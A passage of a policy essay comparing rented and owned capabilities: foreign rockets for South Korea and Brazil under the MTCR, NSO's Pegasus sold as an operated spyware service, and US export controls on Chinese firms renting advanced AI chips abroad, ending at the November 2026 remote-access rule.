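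The United States refused to help with a launcher, so South Korea turned to Russia. Under a 2004 agreement, Russia's Khrunichev centre built the first stage of the Naro-1 rocket and South Korea built the smaller second stage. A rocket stage that size is a Category I item, but MTCR members may sell one to a trusted buyer. Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the MTCR for the United States, said that the sale would "just barely meet the letter but not the spirit" of the regime if Russia supplied only hardware. Crail's *South Korea Attempts First Space Launch* reports that a South Korean diplomat insisted the stage came "ready-made", without production technology.

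South Korea had meant to launch in 2005, but negotiations over technology protection dragged on. The Naro-1 failed in August 2009 and again in June 2010 before it put a satellite into orbit on 30 January 2013, seven weeks after North Korea had reached orbit.

South Korea had started work on its own rocket, later named Nuri, in 2010, without foreign technical help. The expected cost of about $1.9 billion would have bought about 30 launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at its 2014 list price, and the Falcon 9 can carry several times Nuri's payload. In February 2014 NASA told South Korea that it could not use the new rocket to launch payloads for a joint lunar project, apparently because of concerns about missile proliferation. Pinkston wrote that South Korean officials were very surprised but had no intention of stopping. Nuri fell just short of orbit in October 2021 and reached it in June 2022.

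### Brazil and the foreign launch site

Brazil had the most to gain from selling launches, because its launch site at Alcântara is about two degrees from the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket the most help. It joined the MTCR in 1995 and kept developing its own small launcher, the VLS. VLS launches failed in November 1997 and December 1999, and in August 2003 another of the rockets caught fire on the pad, killing 21 people. A plan to launch Ukrainian rockets from Alcântara ended in 2015 without a flight, and Brazil cancelled the VLS in 2016.

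American companies were interested in Alcântara, but they could not simply take a rocket there, because American law would treat moving it to Brazil as an export. Governments solve this problem with a technology safeguards agreement. The host provides the site, and the supplier's staff keep control of the rocket, decide who may enter the areas around it, and take the equipment home. The 1988 agreement with China used the same principle to protect American satellites at a Chinese launch site. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) suggests that such agreements can strengthen the export controls of the MTCR.

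Technology safeguards agreements are the closest that rocketry comes to running a hosted service on someone else's premises. New Zealand signed one in 2016 so that the American company Rocket Lab could launch from its coast. South Korea and Russia signed theirs in 2006, at Washington's urging, and Russia did not ship the first stage of the Naro-1 rocket until it was in force. That agreement also committed both countries to the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to DefenceTalk's *Korea, Russia Enter Full-Fledged Space Partnership*.

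Brazil's experience shows why a host might object. An agreement it signed with the United States in 2000 would have given Americans control over parts of the Alcântara launch site and barred Brazil from spending launch income on developing rockets. Opponents called it a surrender of sovereignty, and Brazil's Congress never ratified it. A new version, signed in March 2019 and in force that December, let Brazil spend the money on its space programme, though still not on Category I rockets. A South Korean company, Innospace, launched a small test rocket from Alcântara in 2023.

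The ban on spending launch income on rockets went beyond protecting American technology. It was meant to stop Brazil from funding its own launcher by selling launches from its soil. Some Brazilians had hoped to do this, and the ban probably did more than any fear of espionage to make the 2000 agreement unpopular with them.

### Washington loosens its policy

For decades the United States applied the MTCR more strictly than the guidelines required. Sean Wilson, a former director of international space policy at the White House, writes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that American officials treated the presumption of denial as an outright ban, even for close allies. They also avoided encouraging new launch programmes in other MTCR countries.

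That began to change on 3 January 2025, when President Biden told officials to consider exports of Category I launchers and their technology case by case for vetted partners with strong export controls. Complete production facilities remained off limits, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). India, which had joined the MTCR in 2016, was one of the intended beneficiaries. On 17 December 2024, a senior official had told reporters that the update would help commercial space cooperation with close partners like India, according to Deccan Herald's *US to update its MTCR export control policies for India* (2024).

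President Trump has continued in the same direction. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), dated 20 August, gave the State and Commerce Departments until 18 December to update export controls so that American companies can sell launch technology to allies and partners. Commerce had already sent a revised rule on space exports to the White House for review in June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). Wilson says the regulations have so far lagged behind the policy, while foreign companies win customers with products not subject to American export rules.

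Canada and the United States finished the substantive negotiation of a technology safeguards agreement in August 2024. A company in Nova Scotia needs the agreement before it can bring in American rockets. But the new policy leaves open whether Canada will get the same export treatment as Australia and Britain, according to the Canadian news site SpaceQ.

### Who stopped building

At least one country gave up its rocket because it could buy launches. In 1971 Britain cancelled its Black Arrow launcher on the grounds that American Scout rockets would be cheaper. The last Black Arrow, already on its way to the launch site in Australia, put a satellite into orbit that October. Britain gave up little of military value, since its submarines already carried American Polaris missiles.

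Other cancellations had more to do with pressure. Taiwan scrapped its launcher in 1990 after the United States refused to supply the booster technology. Argentina cancelled its Condor missile, which might have led to a launcher. South Africa ended work on its rocket soon after Chow's study, when American pressure and a lack of customers both gave it reason to stop. Dozens of other countries own satellites and have never tried to build a launcher, but most of them could not have built one, so their choice is weak evidence about the effect of cheap launches.

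India and South Korea had reasons to build their own rockets that a launch contract could not satisfy. Both faced hostile neighbours with missiles and were developing their own. South Korea was also racing North Korea into orbit. Brazil had less need of a missile after it settled its rivalry with Argentina, and its launcher programme made little progress for years before it ended. That fits the idea that security concerns kept the other two programmes going, although the 2003 accident and a lack of money would also explain Brazil's failure.

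Prestige is harder to weigh, because governments that want a rocket for military reasons have a strong incentive to cite national pride. Pinkston noted that South Korea's space agency generally had to show economic benefits to win government support. The agency, which had to justify a $1.9 billion rocket, planned to sell launches to foreign customers by about 2025, the sort of forecast Chow had warned against.

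Chow may have treated the fear of being cut off too lightly as a motive. He was right that a customer can usually find another seller. In March 2022 the London company OneWeb lost its Russian launches after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by the end of the year it was flying on American and Indian rockets. But India had developed its rocket's cryogenic upper stage itself because Russia withdrew the technology in 1993.

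But in the early 1970s the United States was the only real seller of launches to Western countries, and it set conditions. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat, the international satellite network in which the United States had the largest share. Europe approved its own rocket, Ariane, in 1973, partly to escape such conditions, and first launched it in 1979. By 1992 India was paying for Ariane launches of its INSAT satellites.

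## Spyware sold as an operated service

Unlike a satellite launch, commercial spyware gives the government that buys it a dangerous capability it can use against people. Many governments get it from companies that keep the hardest parts to themselves. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to police forces and intelligence agencies. It can take over a phone remotely, copy its messages and files, and switch on its microphone and camera.

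### Who runs what

NSO's Pegasus spyware is only partly a hosted service. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) describes who runs what, based on NSO manuals and staff testimony disclosed in a lawsuit by WhatsApp. The customer keeps the dashboard and the servers that store the stolen data, often in a server room at its own headquarters. NSO runs most of the attack infrastructure. Its White Services team anonymously registers the accounts, web domains and servers used in attacks, with a separate set for each customer where possible. A relay network carries the spyware to the phone and the stolen data back.

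An attack takes little skill. The operator enters a phone number, and the system works out what kind of phone it is, whether it is switched on and which apps it has. The system then checks the number's country code and the phone's location against the customer's licence, which also limits how many people the customer may target. It then proposes a method in broad terms, such as "iOS Covert" for an iPhone attack that needs no click from the victim. The operator may not learn which software flaw the attack uses.

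An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a steady supply of exploits is the hardest part of the business to copy. Apple and Google keep fixing flaws, so a customer's system stops working unless NSO supplies new exploits. NSO can therefore cut off a customer by ending support.

How much NSO can see is in dispute. Its operations centre watches customers' systems for faults and security alerts, but according to a 2018 manual for customers, NSO staff could not view targets or collected data. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged on 2 December 2026 that NSO had "full access" to what the previous Polish government had collected by spying on him and others. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to requests for comment, according to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. The evidence is better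 against a competitor, Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) found from leaked training videos that Intellexa could remotely enter customers' systems, including those on their own premises.

AI companies can read their customers' requests, but NSO's customers would probably not buy Pegasus if they thought NSO was monitoring how they used it.

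### Who bought it

Commercial spyware has spread widely. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) counts at least 74 governments that contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. It classes 44 of them as autocracies and 30 as democracies. Of the 74, 56 bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. The count includes tools for extracting data from seized phones, so not all 74 had spyware like Pegasus. But governments rarely announce such purchases, so the count probably misses some.

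*Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Atlantic Council, calls this business "access-as-a-service". It divides hacking capability into five parts: finding flaws and writing exploits, building the malicious software, running the servers that control it, managing operations, and training staff. A government that does its own hacking needs all five. Sellers bundle most or all of them, and the report says this bundling has caused proliferation on a scale "not seen in government or criminal spaces" (quoted in The Record).

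Many buyers could not have built the equivalent. Lecigne (2023), in *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*, wrote that Google was tracking more than 30 vendors, which were arming governments unable to develop such tools themselves. Neither Google nor Feldstein and Kot tested what each buyer could have built, but the judgement is plausible. Rwanda, for example, which Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists as a Pegasus buyer, seems unlikely to have been able to find new iPhone flaws every few months. The service was also very good. Google tracked 42 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers used before the software's maker could fix them. It attributed 18 to commercial vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026).

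Some richer buyers could have built more of their spyware themselves. Germany's federal criminal police had written their own surveillance software and still bought a version of Pegasus, as they told a parliamentary committee in 2021. They seem to have rented instead of building, although Germany was an unlikely proliferation risk. The United Arab Emirates bought Pegasus and other vendors' products but also built its own capability by hiring former American intelligence staff, first through an American contractor and then through its own company, DarkMatter.

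The US Justice Department treated what those Americans did as a "defense service", the category that had also covered Hughes and Loral's advice to China on its rockets. In September 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges that included providing such services without a licence. The case suggests that buying spyware does not stop an ambitious government from trying to own the capability, and may even show it which capabilities are worth owning.

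### The vendors' defence

NSO says that it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime, that Israel licenses its exports, and that it investigates complaints. In its first transparency report, in 2021, it said it had 60 customers in 40 countries. It also said it had turned down more than $300 million of sales on human-rights grounds and had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, which cost it more than $100 million in revenue.

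If those figures are right, NSO did refuse and withdraw service, but nobody outside the company can check them because it did not name the customers. NSO says its contracts require customers to hand over their system's logs when it investigates. But an investigation usually starts with a complaint, and people whose phones were infected without their clicking anything don't know there is anything to complain about. Most of the known cases came to light because researchers examined victims' phones or journalists obtained a leaked list of phone numbers.

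NSO's defence is also awkward, because if it cannot see whom its customers target, its audits depend on the honesty of the agencies it is auditing, and if it can, it knew about at least some of the abuse. Its documents mention a system called "Abuse Prevention", but according to Amnesty International, it manages limits on how often a customer may attack the same person, and these limits protect NSO and the customer from discovery.

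The abuse has continued for years after the first scandals. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament's spyware committee was hacked with Pegasus while investigating it. In Poland, the justice minister alleges that a former national prosecutor received weekly reports on the private conversations of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, including matters covered by attorney-client privilege. In December 2026, Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

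Poland is unusual. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who spend years in court and get few answers because governments say the surveillance is a matter of national security. "Lawful use" is a weak safeguard when the customer also decides what is lawful.

NSO blocks most customers from infecting phones that have American or Israeli numbers, and this limit seems to have worked fairly well. It is a policy choice, since the same software could attack those phones. In December 2021, however, news organisations reported that someone had used Pegasus against about a dozen US embassy staff in Uganda. The block was presumably meant to protect people like them, but it relied on country codes and their phones had foreign numbers. NSO said it had cut off the customers concerned.

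### Blacklisted and sued

The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The Commerce Department said that foreign governments had used NSO's tools against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Amazon had already closed accounts linked to the company that summer. NSO was in debt, and in August 2022 it cut about 100 jobs and its chief executive stepped down.

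The listing hurt NSO more than the spyware trade as a whole. Atlantic Council researchers found that American investment in spyware companies rose sharply in 2024, making the United States the largest investor in their sample. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought it. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, when WhatsApp urged the government not to ease the restrictions.

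Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones. NSO first argued that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected the claim. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable under federal and California hacking laws and for breach of contract. She found that NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code to make a modified version of the app, which installed Pegasus on people's phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO had also repeatedly redesigned its software to get around WhatsApp's security fixes.

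The court record showed that NSO built the Pegasus attacks and controlled much of their delivery, which made it hard to believe NSO's claim that only its customers operated the spyware, in any ordinary sense of "operate". In its *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California also penalised NSO for withholding evidence. NSO had offered some of the Pegasus code, but only for Israeli citizens to view in Israel.

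In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. She reasoned that courts had not yet seen enough cases of smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious" (Dawn, *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp*, 2025). The final judgment of $4,447,190 was small compared with NSO's contracts. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid $55 million for Pegasus in 2017.

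The court reduced the damages but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, and this injunction threatened the company more than the damages did. According to the court's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), NSO had argued that the injunction WhatsApp wanted would "force NSO out of business". Asked in 2024 whether NSO still worked to get around WhatsApp's security, its head of research testified that "this is our business". Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed against it and the rulings on liability and damages.

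The order has been difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp (2026) said that it had caught NSO creating test accounts and trying to trick users into clicking malicious links, and it asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. She refused on 16 October. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied on one engineer's description of 23 suspicious accounts and withheld details of how he had found them, for fear of teaching spyware companies to hide better. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk" and found the evidence too thin. WhatsApp had argued that NSO designs its operations to hide the very link that WhatsApp was being asked to prove. The anonymous accounts and servers that hide NSO's customers probably also make it harder to prove in court that NSO violated the order.

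### From service to possession

A leak from a spyware vendor can let anyone keep a capability that customers had only rented. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The files included emails, invoices, source code and working exploits. One exploit attacked a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, and criminals added it to their hacking kits within days, about as quickly as Adobe could issue a fix.

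The leaked source code stayed useful for longer. In 2017 the Finnish security company F-Secure reported that a group it called Callisto had used Hacking Team's spyware against officials, military personnel and journalists in Europe and the South Caucasus. Britain later attributed the group to Russia's security service, the FSB. The leaked invoices also showed that Hacking Team had sold to Sudan, though it had denied doing business there.

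NSO came close to a similar loss in 2018. Israeli prosecutors charged a former employee with stealing Pegasus code and offering it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. NSO recovered the code after the would-be buyer alerted the company.

Thieves could steal an AI model's weights as well as spyware, but spyware also leaks when customers use it, while hosted models mostly do not. Every attack sends at least part of the exploit to the victim's phone, where somebody may capture and study it.

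Google may have found the results of such a leak. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) described attacks on visitors to two Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. Google attributed them with moderate confidence to APT29, a Russian government-backed hacking group. The attackers' iPhone exploit had the same trigger code as one that Intellexa had used in September 2023, which strongly suggested a common author or supplier. About two months after Google discovered a Chrome exploit that NSO had used, the attackers adapted it too.

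Lecigne did not know how APT29 got the exploits. It could have bought them, stolen them or copied them from an attack, and Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* points towards theft. By the time APT29 used them, Apple and Google had fixed the flaws, so the exploits worked only on phones whose owners had not updated. Russia can also write its own exploits, so the leak saved it some work. That is a smaller harm than giving a new government its first way into an iPhone, which the spyware sales had already done many times.

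### What an Israeli licence controls

NSO needs permission from Israel's defence ministry to market Pegasus to a foreign government and again to export it, and the ministry can refuse or decline to renew. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times in 2022 that when the ministry let Saudi Arabia's licence lapse in 2020, NSO could no longer do routine maintenance and the Saudi systems began to crash. The licence was restored after the crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

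The episode shows that Israel could remotely disable a foreign government's intelligence tool, which no government can do to a missile it has already sold. It gave up that power for the sake of relations with a government it was courting. The same reporters found that Israel refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it on Russian numbers, to avoid angering Moscow. Ukraine and Estonia are democracies with an obvious need to spy on Russia, so a regulator concerned mainly with human rights would have approved them more readily than Saudi Arabia.

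In November 2021, after the American blacklisting, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. The shorter list left out Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Mexico and Serbia. If a Serbian agency hacked the Belgrade rector in 2026, Israel either made an exception or let an existing customer stay connected.

A licence controls which governments get the service better than it controls what they do with it. To check how a foreign agency uses the service, Israel would have to inspect that agency's secret operations, and it has little reason to do so. Israel has also worked to stop others from finding out. According to an investigation summarised by The Record, its officials seized documents from NSO to keep them out of the WhatsApp case and obtained a gag order to keep the seizure out of the press.

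Israel's licensing does not bind sellers in other countries. Hacking Team was Italian, and Intellexa, founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, sold Predator through companies in Greece, Ireland and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment table lists both Saudi Arabia and Turkey as customers of NSO, Hacking Team and the German-linked vendor FinFisher. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) reports that brokers and resellers make the supply chain hard for policymakers to follow. A government that Israel bars from buying Pegasus can therefore still buy a similar service if another vendor with comparable exploits is willing to sell to it.

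## Renting restricted chips through the cloud

Israel licenses the Pegasus service itself, whereas American export controls long covered AI chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best processors without a US licence, but it could lawfully rent the same processors in a data centre in Malaysia or Australia. The United States moved to close this gap in November 2026.

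A customer of a hosted model gets only its answers, whereas a customer who rents chips can train a model with its own software and data, copy the finished weights home, and run the model anywhere. Renting chips can therefore spread possession of AI models, even though the provider still owns the chips.

### Why renting was lawful

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the limits by citing the chips' value for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. The controls now apply to Macau and to more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings,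 BIS repeated in May 2026 that an exporter needs a licence to sell to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, even if the chips are going to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to that subsidiary. This was legal because BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly control items, meaning goods, software and technology. The arms regulations applied to Hughes and Loral also control services.

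BIS applied this distinction to cloud computing in a series of advisory opinions, which are letters that answer a company's question about the rules. In January 2009 it concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no controlled item. In January 2011 it considered "deemed exports". When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. BIS decided that cloud providers did not need deemed export licences merely because foreign staff maintained their systems.

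BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014. It also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Hosted AI models fit that description well.

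These opinions made sense when the main worry about a powerful computer was where it was and who could take it apart. The computer's location hardly matters for AI training, because a remote customer can use nearly all of the chips' capabilities.

In May 2025 BIS warned that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Commercial customers had no reason to announce such a purpose, so the warning did not restrict ordinary rentals.

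### Chinese customers abroad

The Wall Street Journal has covered several of these rentals. In 2024 it reported that Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, had raised money to put more than 300 servers with Nvidia H100 chips into a data centre in Brisbane. Within weeks the servers were running jobs for a company in Beijing. In 2025 it reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which would have taken too long to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 Nvidia servers to train a model on the data, and planned to fly home with its parameters.

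Later in 2025 the newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. An American server maker had sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, and the intended user was INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. No Chinese company owned the chips, so the arrangement appeared to comply with the rules. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a plan for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud.

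The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL (recounted in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

The biggest known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending them there would have been smuggling, but renting them out in Malaysia was not. Nvidia said in 2025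 that it had found no sign that chips were diverted.

These figures come from journalists with documents or inside sources, and nobody publishes a count of all the chips that Chinese companies rent. The reports do show that renting was a normal way for Chinese companies, including some of the largest, to get chips they could not buy.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to limit the supply of chips to third countries with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. The caps covered Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, so the rule would have reduced the number of chips available to rent there without restricting renting itself.

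The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, listed as ECCN 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list. The control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt. Anyone sending controlled weights abroad would have needed a licence or an exception, including a developer that wanted to host its own model in a foreign data centre. The control did not apply to foreign customers who only sent requests to a model, because they received no weights.

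The Diffusion Rule thus restricted possession of the strongest models but not their use, which is close to what defenders of hosted access recommend. How well it would have worked is unknown, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives BIS's reasons as the burden on industry, harm to American innovation and the resentment of countries that the rule had made second-tier partners.

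The announcement did not repeal the regulation, however, which stayed on the books for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies still faced some risk, since the government has five years to bring an export case and could change its mind.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the Export Administration Regulations. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, as well as the export of those items. The House passed a version in 2024, but it went no further. The House passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

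The bill then went to the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls. It had not become law when BIS acted in November under its existing powers. Closing the gap seems to have been popular with both parties, given the margin in the House. The executive branch was more divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way.

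BIS published its rule soon after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

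### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately while the public had 60 days to comment. As a presidential order requires, it uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the controls cover the same kinds of chips as before.

The rule controls cloud computing through the chips that run it, without declaring the service an export. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who the customers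 are. BIS decides applications case by case.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American chip controls. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one big service among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

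The rule also applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai company buys chips for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese laboratory. The company now needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because the EAR treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer". This holds even if the company bought the chips second-hand. It also holds if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

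Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a ban, probably because an operator that continues an old service has made no new export or transfer for BIS to license. The threat could still work, since a data-centre company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

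Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on such systems, so the exemption lets them keep part of their foreign computing.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

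Finally, the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. That leaves no standing export classification specific to the weights of closed AI models, although in June 2026 the government had issued an order against foreign access to two Anthropic models. The repeal removes a dormant licence requirement for American developers that send weights to a foreign data centre to host their models. The security of those weights depends mostly on the developer and the data centre.

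### What fits under the threshold

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used for many well-known models, peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold allows about 760 H100s, or about 300 Blackwell chips at roughly 40,000 TPP each.

A cluster at the threshold has a peak speed of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second (12,000,000 divided by 16), whichever chips it uses. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it could perform at most 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of peak speed, which would give about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

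DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments. A cluster of 760 chips supplies about 1.6 million hours in 90 days, nearly three-fifths of what the run used, and could finish the run in about five months. The same cluster would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

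The rentals that journalists had documented were all well above the threshold:

| Reported rental | Chips | Size relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company in Brisbane, 2024 | More than 300 servers, or about 2,400 H100s | About 3 times |
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 8 times |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, planned in 2026 | About 36,000 Blackwell chips | More than 100 times |

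These comparisons assume eight chips in each server, the usual number, and that the customer had the whole cluster.

The threshold is also tighter than the allowance it replaces. Under the Diffusion Rule, one customer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

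The rule is aimed at large training runs, and a Chinese company can still do a lot below the limit. It can adapt an existing open-weight model, run experiments or serve a finished model to many users, all of which take far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies. Combining the chips for one training run would be hard, because they have to exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow, but they could run many separate experiments.

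### The case for controlling rentals

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If the United States has good reason to keep a Chinese developer from owning 10,000 advanced chips, it has nearly the same reason to keep it from renting them, because the developer ends up with the same model either way. BIS says the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with its controls on physical shipments. The uses it fears include cyber-espionage, developing more effective weapons and stealing algorithms.

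A good reply is that access to a rented chip is easier to take away. A government cannot get back chips it has let a rival buy, but it can order a data centre in Johor to close an account, as the 90-day deadline is meant to do. On this view, renting was safer than selling, kept Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, and replaced chips they would have ordered from Huawei or another Chinese maker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly argued in 2025 that selling weaker chips to China would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology.

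The reply is right about the chips, but cutting off a customer does not recover a model it has already trained. The reply also overstates how much renting discouraged Chinese chipmaking. Beijing subsidised its own chip industry throughout and in 2025 pressed Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's products. India and South Korea likewise kept developing rockets even though they could buy launches. Renting may well have reduced private companies' demand for Chinese chips, since they prefer whatever works best, but the Chinese government had security reasons for making its own chips, and renting could not satisfy them.

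American policy on direct sales has not been consistent with the November rule either. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen its remote users to keep out prohibited parties. A Chinese company may therefore be allowed to own certain chips at home, while a data centre abroad needs a licence to rent it large numbers of the same chips. Both are reviewed case by case, so the inconsistency may matter less in practice.

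### Enforcement

The rule works only if people in the supply chain know who is using the chips. INF Tech was several contracts away from Nvidia, and Alibaba used chips in Johor through one company, in a data centre owned by another. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners, but a customer that wants to hide can set up a company with a nominee owner.

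The exemption for recommender systems means the operator has to know what the customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Training a recommender uses the same chips as training a language model, and cloud customers generally do not let the operator read their data. Power use and network traffic give some clues, but an operator that earns millions from an account has little reason to examine them closely.

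If McGuire is right that Commerce fought the rule to the end, the department that least wanted the rule must now enforce it, by judging licence applications and investigating violations.

### The cost to other countries

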